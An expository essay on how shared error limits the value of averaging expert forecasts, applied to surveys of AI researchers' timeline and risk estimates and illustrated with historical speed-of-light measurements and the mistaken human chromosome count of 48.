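# Correlated error in expert surveys of AI timelines and risk

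## What averaging does to the errors of many forecasters

In expert surveys of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers estimate when machines will reach some level of ability and how likely advanced AI is to do great harm. Organisers usually publish the replies as one central figure, such as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, or a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Pooling many replies improves on a single opinion because people err in different ways and the differences partly cancel. Shared error, the part that most respondents have in common, does not cancel, however many people reply. Statisticians call errors with such a common part correlated. Experts' estimates about AI may consistently err in the same direction, for instance by giving dates that are too late, but this is hard to establish because the most important forecast events have not happened.

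*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest of these surveys, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The 2047 date is its pooled forecast, based on 1,714 replies, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 95% confidence band around that forecast is narrower than the one from the team's 2022 survey of 738 people. According to a note under the chart, the band narrowed because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of what the average respondent thinks, not because the respondents' predictions had moved closer together.

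The band measures how far the average might shift if a different set of researchers from the same field had replied. It doesn't measure the distance between the field's average and the actual date. If every AI researcher had answered, the band would have shrunk to nothing, but that distance would have stayed the same. Such bands are usually computed by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new random sample from the actual respondents and pools their forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a similar survey from 2019, used 10,000 such samples. Every sample contains the same shared error, so that error doesn't widen the band.

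### Individual and shared error

A forecaster's error is the forecast minus the truth, so a date that is twenty years too late has an error of +20. This error has an individual part, which is independent of other forecasters' errors, and a part that forecasters share. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses a model of this kind for professional forecasts of growth and inflation, in which each economist's error is the sum of a shock common to all of them and a term specific to that economist.

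Suppose that n people forecast the same date. Each person's error has a standard deviation of s years, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of the sum of all n errors has n terms of size s², one per person, and n(n − 1) terms of size r·s², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

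s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If r is 0, this reduces to s²/n, which falls towards zero as respondents join. If r is positive, it falls towards a floor of r·s², the variance of the shared error. Only the individual errors, each with a variance of (1 − r)s², average away. The derivation treats all forecasters alike, but Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula also holds when some forecasters are better than others and some pairs are more alike than others, provided that s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by s².

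Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, turned the loss into a head count. They worked out how many fully independent forecasters would be as reliable as a correlated group. Setting s²/m equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters, in the form in which Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), restate it:

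m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As the number of forecasters, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent forecasters, m, approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Survey statisticians use the same correction, following Leslie Kish's 1965 work, when the people in a sample resemble one another. Clemen and Winkler described the upper limits as "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, were still surprised by how little another correlated expert usually adds.

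If each of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gives one date and s is 30 years, the formula puts the standard error of the average (its standard deviation) at 0.6 years when r is 0. When r is 0.3, the standard error is 16 years, and the 2,778 respondents are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. Counting only the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question changes neither of the last two figures. The values of s and r are illustrative, since nobody can measure r for a date that has not yet arrived, but the standard error is sensitive to r even when r is very small.

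| Correlation r | Effective number, 10 people | Effective number, 100 people | Effective number, 2,778 people | Standard error, 2,778 people, s = 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 | 0.6 years |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 | 3.1 years |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 9.5 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 21 years |

If respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice when comparing any two of them, averaging all 2,778 forecasts would reduce error only as much as averaging fewer than a hundred independent ones. Measured correlations between experts in other fields are often well above 0.3. In Diebold and colleagues' study of economists, averaging five to ten forecasters gave most of the benefit that averaging could give.

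We cannot estimate r from the replies to a single question, because everyone's answer contains the same shared error and the differences between answers reflect only individual error. With s at 30 years and r at 0.3, the replies would have a standard deviation of about 25 years. An organiser who calculated the standard error from that spread would get half a year, when the right figure is 16 years. A wide spread of opinion does not rule out a large shared error, since forecasters can disagree by decades and still all give dates that are too late.

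### Bracketing

A second relation needs no assumption about correlations. It is an identity, true of any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose three forecasters guess 2040, 2050 and 2060, and the event happens in 2030. Their errors are 10, 20 and 30 years. The squared errors are 100, 400 and 900, which average 467. The guesses have a variance of 67 around their mean of 2050. That mean is 20 years late, so its squared error is 400, which equals the average squared error minus the variance (467 − 67).

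Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. This is the main sound reason to pool forecasts. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* quotes Robert Clemen's 1989 review of the forecasting literature, which called the results "virtually unanimous" in favour of combining predictions. The gain can be tiny, though, and the average can still be less accurate than the best forecaster, who in this example was only ten years off.

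If the event comes in 2050 instead, the same three guesses have an average squared error of 67 and a variance of 67, and their mean is exactly right. The forecasters disagree as much as before, but the truth now lies between their guesses, so the early and late ones offset each other. Larrick and Soll, in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), call this bracketing. They point out that when two estimates fall on different sides of the truth, their average must have a smaller error than the two judges have on average. Shared error makes bracketing rare. When all the estimates fall on one side, their mean has the same absolute error as the forecasters have on average. With the event in 2030, for example, the three forecasters are off by 20 years on average, and so is their mean.

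Taking the median does not remove a shared error, because the error moves the whole set of answers, including the middle one. A median does protect against a few wild answers, which are individual errors. If the third forecaster had said 2300, the mean would have jumped to 2130 and the median would have stayed at 2050, which is still twenty years late. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the median of the curves' parameters. They also took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The two methods gave differently shaped forecasts but almost the same year for a 50% chance, about 2060. This agreement suggests that outliers had little effect on that date, but it can't rule out a shared error, which would have moved both results.

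### Where shared error can come from

Bracketing depends on people approaching the question differently. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Jack Soll attributes it to differences in information, training and methods. Experts in the same field tend to share much of all three.

Broomell and Budescu built a model of why experts' opinions correlate. Each expert forms an opinion as a weighted average of the available cues, meaning pieces of evidence, plus some random noise. Two experts' opinions are more correlated when the cues resemble one another and when the experts weigh them alike, and less correlated when the experts' judgments are noisier. The resemblance between cues was central. For AI, the cues might be benchmark scores, the growth of computing power and the memory of earlier disappointments. If several of these reflect one underlying trend,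 experts who consult all of them still have roughly one piece of evidence. Common training leads experts to weigh cues alike, since people who learned the same methods tend to find the same evidence convincing. The resulting agreement does harm when the shared evidence, or the shared way of reading it, is misleading. It is not a fault in itself, since two experts who are both right also agree, and noise would lower their agreement without making either more accurate.

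Question wording can also push everyone in the same direction. For the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents into two groups. One group was given probabilities and asked for years, and the other was given years and asked for probabilities. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Differences caused by a question's form rather than its content are called framing effects. Because the groups were assigned at random, a real difference of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. If both figures estimate the same date, at least one is off by 8.5 years or more. Surveying more people would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't shrink it.

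About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. If those who declined hold different views from those who answered, the average suffers from non-response bias. Grace and colleagues looked for this bias and found none large enough to matter much. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had somewhat weaker citation records and were more likely to work at universities than those who declined, but they saw no worrying distortion either. These checks compare respondents with other AI researchers, so they cannot detect an outlook shared by the whole profession, which could arise if people with certain expectations are more likely to enter it or stay in it.

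The last source is social influence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites 2011 research by Lorenz and colleagues, who found that influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. The identity shows how this can happen. If the three forecasters talk until their guesses are 2048, 2050 and 2052, the variance falls from 67 to under 3. With the event in 2030, the average squared error also falls, from 467 to 403, so the typical member has improved slightly. The group's average is still 2050, and its squared error is still 400. An outsider who takes agreement as a sign of reliability will trust the group more, even though its average is no more accurate.

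### A shared accident or a lasting bias

If HLMI arrived in 2031, the 2023 forecast would have been sixteen years too late. AI researchers could have a directional bias, a shared error that keeps the same sign over many questions. The error could equally be due to an event that nobody could have foreseen, and that might as easily have delayed HLMI.

The second possibility alone is enough to correlate everyone's errors. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) describes a simple case with independent, unbiased forecasters. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of f, and the outcome has a standard deviation of u around its predictable value, the errors have a correlation of u²/(f² + u²), because each one includes the same surprise. With f at 25 years and u at 16.4, the correlation is 0.3, the value in the survey example, even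 though nobody has reasoned badly. A high correlation between errors therefore doesn't prove bias, but it does mean that the average deserves less confidence than the number of respondents suggests.

The variance formula assumes that errors average zero in the long run, so it leaves out bias, a consistent tendency to overestimate or underestimate. Yaniv et al. (2012) include it by describing an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. If a group's forecasts are b years too late on average, the expected squared error of their mean is b² plus the variance. Recruiting more people of the same kind reduces neither b² nor the variance's floor of r·s².

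The group's error on a single question combines accident and bias. Averaging the signed errors over many questions can separate them, because accidents go both ways and average out, while a lasting bias remains. Suppose that shared accidents have a standard deviation of 16 years and the group has a bias of 10 years towards late dates. On a single question, that bias is hard to distinguish from an accident. Over 25 independent questions, the average signed error has a standard error of about 3 years, so a bias of 10 years is easy to detect. The average absolute error would not work for this purpose, because it is large with or without a bias.

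Such a test requires forecasting questions that resolve, meaning that the outcome settles them. The rules for resolution matter. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an event happens one week after the question's deadline. The question resolves as "no", and a forecaster who gave the event a high probability scores badly despite being nearly right.

Forecasts on most resolved questions about AI are probabilities, and the standard way to score them is the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a squared error, so the identity applies to it, and the average forecast of a group scores at least as well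 as its members do on average. But bracketing cannot occur on a single yes-or-no question, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and all forecasts between those values miss it on the same side.

It therefore takes many questions to tell whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low. The test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. If experts give a long series of AI milestones 20% on average and 40% of the milestones are reached on time, the experts tend to underestimate progress. Some studies compare the experts' scores with those of superforecasters, generalists selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

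Errors can also be correlated across questions. A single unexpected advance may bring forward the dates of twenty milestones, and a forecaster who did not anticipate it will predict dates that are too late for all twenty. The formula for the effective number applies with questions in place of people. At a correlation of 0.3 between the errors on different questions, 25 resolved questions provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. Long lists of milestones from the same few years are thus weaker evidence of a directional bias than their length suggests, and outcomes from separate decades or fields are stronger evidence.

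## The speed of light and other physical constants

A physical constant does not change, so a much better measurement can later reveal the size and direction of earlier errors. Between 1935 and 1941, for example, three groups of physicists published values for the speed of light that agreed closely with one another but were all 16 to 22 km/s too low.

The figure used today for the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s. The Particle Data Group (2026) lists it as exact, because physicists fixed the value in 1983 and now define the metre by it. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, trace it to a 1972 measurement with an uncertainty of about 0.001 km/s. Any error is far too small to matter here, so we can treat the figure as the true value.

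### Measurements from 1935 to 1950

Albert Michelson measured the speed of light with a rotating mirror. The mirror reflects a beam to a distant fixed mirror and turns slightly before the light comes back, so the returning beam leaves at a small angle. The experimenter calculates the speed from that angle. Michelson began a large version of this experiment in California in 1929 and died early in the work. His collaborators Pease and Pearson took almost 3,000 readings over two years and published a value of 299,774 km/s in 1935. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) covers the later measurements.

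Anderson and Hüttel used a different method. They sent flickering light down a short path and a long one, and worked out the speed from the difference in the flicker's timing. Anderson obtained 299,771 in 1937 and 299,776 in 1941, and Hüttel obtained 299,771 in 1940. The 1937 and 1940 papers originally gave 299,764 and 299,768, but a correction for the effect of air, which Raymond Birge had suggested, brought both figures closer to the 1935 result.

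Birge chaired the physics department at Berkeley and recommended values of the constants for all physicists to use. He searched the literature for measurements and often reworked the original data. Bokulich and Bocchi recount in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that in 1929 he adopted an earlier result of Michelson's for the speed of light, 299,796 ± 4 km/s, a range that contains today's value. By 1941 he had found errors in that result and corrected it. He then averaged it with seven others, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and got 299,776 ± 4 km/s. He hoped the value had "at last settled down".

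The accepted value of the speed of light changed again within a decade. In 1947 Louis Essen, in England, published a higher value, which he measured from the resonance of radio waves in a metal cylinder. Erik Bergstrand, in Sweden, timed flickering light over several kilometres, and Carl Aslakson, an American surveyor, used radar. When DuMond and Cohen revised the constants in 1952, they left out every measurement of the speed of light before Aslakson's.

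| Year | Result | Value (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Error (km/s) | Error ÷ stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Birge, recommended | 299,796 | 4 | +3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 | 3.1 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 | 1.4 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 | 2.1 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 | 1.2 |
| 1941 | Birge, recommended | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 | 4.1 |
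| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1957 | International Scientific Radio Union, adopted | 299,792.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Birge's 1941 value differed from the true value by 4.1 times its stated uncertainty of ±4. If that uncertainty is a standard deviation, as Isaac takes it to be, and errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, an error that large should occur about once in 25,000 measurements. But physicists of the period often quoted a "probable error", a range with an even chance of containing the true value, and Bokulich and Bocchi describe Birge's figures in those terms. If the ±4 is a probable error, the standard deviation is 5.9, the value was off by 2.8 standard deviations, and the chance of an error that large is about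 1 in 180.

Averaging the four measurements from 1935 to 1941 barely reduces the error, because all four were too low. Their mean is 299,773 km/s, which is 19.5 km/s below the true value. The squared error of a mean equals the average squared error of the measurements minus their variance. Here the average squared error is 383 and the variance is 4.5, so the squared error of the mean is about 379, a reduction of about 1%.

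### Why the results agreed

The eight results behind Birge's recommendation came from six investigators using four different methods, and they agreed with one another twice as well as their error bars implied. Birge had relied on that variety because each method has its own systematic errors, which repeating the procedure does not reduce. Looking back in 1957, he wrote that one would hardly expect these errors all to have the same direction and roughly the same size.

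Birge's explanation was that experimenters stop looking for faults once their result is close to the accepted value. A new precision apparatus usually gives readings far from that value because it still has many faults. The investigator tracks them down one by one until the result comes close. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. According to Bokulich and Bocchi, he got the idea from his colleague Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate who was describing his own laboratory experience.

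This process can occur without dishonesty. Suppose that the true speed of light is 299,792 km/s, the accepted value is 299,776, and an apparatus has three faults, which add 30, add 15 and subtract 20. Its first reading is 299,817. The experimenter corrects the first fault, and the reading drops to 299,787. This is still 11 above the accepted value, so the experimenter keeps looking, finds the second fault and corrects it, which lowers the reading to 299,772. This is close to the accepted value, so the experimenter stops looking and never finds the third fault. Both corrections were sound, but correcting the third fault as well would have given the true value.

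Experimenters who work this way publish results that cluster around the accepted value, even when that value is wrong. They then share an error even though their instruments have nothing in common. This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and set aside their own evidence. These experimenters gather their own evidence, and the accepted value affects only how long they check it.

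Birge's account is a conjecture about what happened in the 1930s, based on Lawrence's general experience and not on Anderson's or Hüttel's notebooks. Part of the agreement may have arisen because Anderson and Hüttel used the same kind of light modulator. Birge himself may also have contributed to it. Isaac points out that Birge had already proposed 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly from preliminary data from the California experiment. He later chose which results to combine, corrected several of them and assigned some of their error bars.

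### The check from wartime radar

The accepted value for the speed of light first caused trouble in radar navigation, rather than in attempts to measure it. During the Second World War, British and American aircraft navigated by radar systems called Oboe and Shoran. In Shoran, the aircraft sent a signal to two ground stations at known positions, which sent it back. Multiplying the delay by the speed of radio waves (the speed of light, corrected for air) gave the distance to each station, and the two distances fixed the aircraft's position.

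If the assumed speed is too low, every measured distance is too short by the same proportion. An error of 16.5 km/s is 55 parts in a million, or 5.5 metres in every 100 kilometres. Oboe's engineers noticed consistent discrepancies during the war and found that a speed of 299,787.6 km/s removed most of them.

Aslakson wanted to use Shoran for mapping by flying an aircraft across the line between two ground stations and recording the smallest sum of its distances to them, which gives the length of the line. He could compare these lengths with distances that surveyors had measured by triangulation. In his memoir *Earth Measurer*, Aslakson (1980) recalls that the error grew with distance at a very uniform rate. A wrong value for the speed of light produces an error proportional to length, whereas a fixed delay in the electronics would add the same amount to every line.

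The engineer who had invented Shoran also discovered that the readings changed when people walked around the parked aircraft, because reflected signals altered the signal strength, and Aslakson's team had to develop a correction. Aslakson checked the instruments and the calculations before working backwards from the surveyed distances to the speed of light, which came out at 299,792.4 km/s. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair, at the Army Map Service, had independently analysed the same discrepancy. Her result implied 299,792.3 km/s.

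The surveyed distances did not depend on anyone's value for the speed of light, so they could not contain the error that the laboratory measurements shared. They also had a practical use in navigation, where a wrong position gives people a reason to keep looking for the fault. However, Aslakson's work was not completely independent of the other new measurements. He mentions in his memoir that he read about Essen's value while he was still puzzling over the discrepancy, and found that it brought his distances into line. This could have started a second bandwagon, but Camplair's analysis makes that unlikely, and the far more precise measurements of later decades rule it out.

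### A wider error bar

The error in the 1935 result looks so large partly because Birge gave the result an uncertainty of ±6. The experimenters' own paper reported an average deviation of ±11. Their readings formed a sharp peak with long tails on either side, and Birge based his figure only on those in the peak, which he considered good. He attributed the rest to unknown faults. Cohen and DuMond calculated in 1965 that the standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3. With that figure, the 1935 result is about 1.4 standard deviations from today's value (Isaac gives 1.3), which is an ordinary discrepancy.

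On this reading, the experiment was less precise than people believed, and that explains nearly everything. This accounts well for the 1935 result alone, but less well for the four results together. If we give the 1935 result its wider error bar, keep the stated uncertainties of the other three, and combine all four as independent measurements, the weighted average is 299,772.7 with a standard error of 6.3. That is 3.1 standard errors from the true value. According to a footnote in a preprint of Isaac's article, later reviewers also widened Hüttel's error bar, from 10 to 15. This reduces the gap to 2.7 standard errors, which is still too large to attribute comfortably to chance.

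Wider error bars also make the agreement harder to explain, since less precise experiments should scatter more. The four results lie within 5 km/s of one another. With independent errors of the stated size, results would agree this closely only about once in a hundred trials, and widening the 1935 error bar makes such agreement slightly less likely. The calculation is rough, because two of the four results are Anderson's, but it suggests both overconfidence and shared error. Birge's ±6 was too narrow for one experiment, and his ±4 for the combination was too narrow partly because he treated the experiments as independent.

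### Other constants

Henrion and Fischhoff (2002; first published 1986) asked in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* whether the speed of light was unusual. They compared published measurements and recommended values of several constants with the best modern figures. Recommended values are the stricter test because the people who issue them are supposed to allow for every source of uncertainty, including those that individual experimenters miss.

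Henrion and Fischhoff used the surprise index, the share of true values that fall outside the central 98% of a stated distribution. A well-calibrated source has an index of 2%. Under a normal curve, a surprise is a miss of more than about 2.3 standard deviations, so Birge's 1941 value counts as one on either reading of his ±4. CCSP (2008), a draft report of the US Climate Change Science Program, reproduces their chart for the speed of light, in which the error bars on the recommended values exclude the modern figure for about 25 years. Henrion and Fischhoff found the same pattern in the recommended values of Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron.

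A shared error can arise without any pull towards an expected answer, as happened with the charge of the electron. In 1912 Robert Millikan calculated the charge from the motion of tiny oil drops in air, a method that requires the viscosity of air. The published figure for viscosity was wrong, so his value for the charge was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations. Physicists took about 15 years to discover the error. Because they used the charge to calculate other atomic constants, those were wrong too. A reviewer who counted each affected constant as a separate test of physicists' judgment would have counted one mistake several times.

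Henrion and Fischhoff also describe a quantity from particle physics that measures a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains the gap.

### How often large errors occur

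These cases were chosen because they are striking, so they don't show how common such errors are. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, examined several hundred series of measurements in nuclear and particle physics. He divided each old result's error by its stated uncertainty, treating a later measurement at least four times as precise as the true value. The resulting distribution was heavy-tailed, meaning that errors of several standard deviations were far more common than they would be under a normal curve.

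Shlyakhter showed how errors much larger than the stated uncertainty could arise. He assumed that every scientist's errors follow a normal curve, but that its true width is t times the stated one, where t varies from case to case and is never below 1. Mixing normal curves of different widths gives a distribution whose tails fall off roughly as e^(−|x|/u), where x is the error in stated uncertainties and u measures how badly scientists misjudge their own precision. This is much slower than a normal tail, which falls off roughly as e^(−x²/2). Shlyakhter estimated that u is about 1 for physical constants. At that value, an error as large as Birge's, 4.1 stated uncertainties, has a probability of about 1 in 25, compared with 1 in 25,000 under a normal curve of the stated width.

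Shlyakhter found much larger values of u for forecasts. He compared the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 133 countries with the actual figures for 1985, and official US energy projections from the 1980s with the outcomes in 1990. In both cases u was about 3, which implies a roughly one in five chance of an error larger than 4.1 times the stated uncertainty. He had to judge what the forecasters meant by their "high" and "low" variants, and assumed a 68% chance that the truth would fall between them. If they meant a higher chance, they were more overconfident than these values of u suggest.

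Physicists' estimates of their own uncertainty did not improve with experience. In successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime, the errors shrank over the years, but the error bars shrank too, and the ratio of error to error bar did not improve.

Bailey (2016, *Not Normal*) examined a much larger collection of about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty, so he did not need to know the true value. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, and the multiple of that uncertainty needed to cover 95% of the differences.

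| Field | Measurements | Disagree by more than 5 | Range covering 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 12% | 9.0 |
| Physical constants | 320 | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Normal curve | – | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

Measurements of the physical constants agreed poorly despite the constants' importance. The sample covers only seven constants, and many of the most extreme disagreements come from the gravitational constant, which is notoriously difficult to measure. Without it, the disagreements were less extreme but still far from normally distributed.

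The largest disagreements were in the comparisons between laboratories, where several laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Differences in skill and equipment may explain some of that, but we would also expect it if knowing the accepted answer makes results in other fields agree better than they should. The 2017 journal version of *Not Normal* adds a more direct sign of this effect. In physics, measurements published within a few years of each other agreed better than measurements published far apart, while medical studies showed no such pattern. Bailey attributes the pattern in physics to either expectations or shared methods, which the data cannot separate.

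Some experimenters publish results that disagree with the accepted value. In 1996 the German national metrology institute reported a gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from it. The team took eight years to find the cause, a plausible but wrong assumption about one component of the apparatus. Birge's stopping rule therefore describes a tendency with exceptions, though one strong enough to show up in the statistics of some fields.

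### Shared direction and overconfidence

Most of this evidence concerns the size of errors, not their direction. The surprise index counts misses on either side equally, and Shlyakhter's curves and Bailey's comparisons use absolute values. They show that scientists' error bars are too narrow, but not that a group's errors tend to fall on the same side.

Bailey's method can also barely detect the kind of error that misled Birge, because an error shared by two results cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The 1935 result and Anderson's 1941 result differ by 2 km/s, about an eighth of their combined uncertainty, so they would appear to be in excellent agreement. The error shows up only when either result is compared with a postwar measurement. Collections like Bailey's could therefore miss a good deal of shared error, particularly where a mistaken consensus still holds.

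All four measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 were too low, so errors within a single period did share a direction. Over a longer time, the direction changed. In his 1941 review, Birge averaged five measurements made before 1907 and got 299,873 km/s, about 80 km/s too high. Those five had also agreed well with each other. Some physicists took the drop between the older and newer results as evidence that light was slowing down, or that its speed rose and fell in a regular cycle. Birge rejected both ideas. His own recommended value was 3.5 km/s too high in 1929 and 16.5 km/s too low in 1941.

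Physicists in each period thus shared an error, but no directional bias lasted from one period to the next. This makes sense if they were drawn toward the accepted value, since nothing about the work gives a physicist a reason to want a low number. The sign of the error would then depend on which value the field happened to accept first. The errors in the energy projections Shlyakhter studied had even less of a shared direction. He kept their signs and found them spread about evenly around zero across the sectors of the economy, so the forecasters were badly overconfident but not consistently too high or too low.

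The history of measuring physical constants suggests that error bars in surveys of AI researchers are probably too narrow, and that close agreement among people who know the same published figure is weak evidence that the figure is right. This history gives no reason to expect the forecast dates to be too late rather than too early.

Physicists also have an argument for keeping error bars narrow. Bokulich and Bocchi explain that the committee now maintaining the recommended constants prefers precision to safety, because a generous margin for unknown faults would hide the discrepancies that lead people to discover those faults. If Birge had written ±20, the radar engineers' figures would have fallen inside his range and might have attracted less attention. The policy suits a field in which a better measurement will arrive in a few years, but it is a poor guide for someone who has to act on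 the number before then.

### Blind analysis

If experimenters stop looking for faults when they reach the expected answer, one remedy is to hide from them whether they have reached it. In blind analysis, someone adds a secret offset to the data before analysis begins. The experimenters look for faults, choose their corrections and settle their method while seeing only the shifted numbers. They then remove the offset and publish whatever result they get. If someone outside the laboratory had shifted Anderson's data by an amount unknown to him, he could not have known whether his result was near 299,774, and he would have needed some other reason to stop looking for faults.

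The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab used an elaborate form of blind analysis for its 2021 result. The experiment measures how fast the magnetic axis of a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, rotates in a magnetic field, and the result could contradict the standard theory of particle physics. An outsider set the clock that timed the data slightly off its nominal rate and kept the amount secret. Six groups then analysed the data separately, using different statistical techniques. Each group had a further secret offset of its own, so they couldn't steer towards one another's answers. Once every group had finished, they removed the six offsets, compared results and decided to publish. They learned the true clock rate only after that decision. The result was 4.2 standard deviations from the theoretical prediction at the time.

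Isaac describes blinding as a way of turning bias into noise. Experimenters may still stop too early, but their stopping point no longer depends on the accepted value, so their remaining errors should differ between laboratories and partly cancel in an average. Blinding does not remove errors that come from a shared input. An analyst working blind on Millikan's oil drops would still have used the same wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

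## Herding among scientists

Birge had no record of the readings that Anderson and Hüttel got before they stopped looking for faults. Scientists herd when they move their stated result towards what others have reported, but they can also reach the same wrong result independently if they all work with the same poor material. It is hard to tell which happened without knowing what they observed as well as what they published. Some of that information survives for the number of chromosomes in a human cell.

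A normal human cell has 46 chromosomes, the threadlike bodies that carry the genes. From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists believed the number was 48. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) reports that 40 or more studies confirmed the count of 48 over those 33 years.

### How biologists arrived at 48

The earliest counts of human chromosomes used tissue from corpses, in which chromosomes quickly clump together, and gave totals of around 24. The Belgian biologist Hans von Winiwarter used fresh tissue from operations instead. In 1912 he reported 48 chromosomes in women and 47 in men, because he thought men had an unpaired X chromosome.

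Theophilus Painter, at the University of Texas, obtained fresh testicular tissue from three men in a state mental institution. *The Y-Chromosome in Mammals* (Painter, 1921) gave counts from 45 to 48 and added that the clearest cells so far showed only 46. Painter had found a small Y chromosome paired with the X, so he expected an even total, either 46 or 48. He offered samples to any experienced colleague who wanted to check.

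Within months Painter had settled on 48 chromosomes. Glass (1990), a former student, explains in his memoir *Theophilus Shickel Painter* that some cells seemed to show 46 and others 48, and that Painter went by his "best cell". Kevles (1985) suggests in *Human Chromosomes* that agreement with von Winiwarter's figure for women may have made Painter more confident. Painter also counted 24 in cells that should contain half the full number.

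Deference played at most a small part at this stage, because most biologists regarded von Winiwarter's result as an anomaly and there was no accepted number. Painter's main opponent in the following years was von Winiwarter, so the dispute over the male number was between 47 and 48. Both were too high, and averaging them would not have corrected the error.

### Poor slides or deference

There is good evidence that the slides were bad enough to mislead an honest observer. Technicians set the tissue in paraffin and cut it into thin slices, so one cell's chromosomes could end up in two or three slices. A chromosome cut in two might be counted twice, which raised totals. Chromosomes also overlapped, and a bent one could look like two straight ones. The geneticist Tao-Chiuh Hsu later examined some of Painter's slides and found the chromosomes so clumped and chopped that he was amazed Painter had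 come close to the right count.

Painter knew about these problems. In a 1924 paper he described drawing all the chromosomes in a cell before he counted any, which was a simple form of blinding. He also explained a total of 50 in one figure there by saying that the blade had probably cut some chromosomes in two. That was a reasonable correction, but an observer who expects 48 will look for cut pieces in a cell that shows 50 and may not in one that shows 48.

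The main evidence for deference comes from the 1950s, when slides improved but researchers still miscounted human chromosomes. In 1952 Hsu discovered that adding distilled water to the rinsing solution makes cells swell and their chromosomes spread apart. He recalled having trouble counting 48 in many of the cells, but he reported 48 anyway. Makino and Hughes independently discovered the effect that year, and according to Ferguson-Smith they also got the number wrong.

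Paul Polani, a London physician, had a similar experience in 1955. He was studying women with Turner syndrome and suspected that they lacked one X chromosome. His team counted 45 chromosomes in one cell, the correct number for a person missing one. They distrusted the count, partly because the accepted total of 48 implied that there should be 47.

The strongest evidence comes from Lund, Sweden, where Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander were studying liver cells from human embryos in the spring of 1955. They repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and suspended the study because they could not find the expected 48. Tjio and Levan reported this in *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956) after seeing the group's photographs, which clearly showed 46. They added that many published photographs, including one of Hsu's, fitted 46 better than 48.

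Hsu's account is weaker evidence, because he was recalling the mistake after it had been corrected. His method also left the chromosomes' outlines blurred, and Tjio and Levan thought it still made exact counts difficult. Some of the miscounting after 1952 may therefore have been honest error. The Lund group's decision is harder to explain that way, since they repeatedly counted 46 and assumed they had missed two chromosomes.

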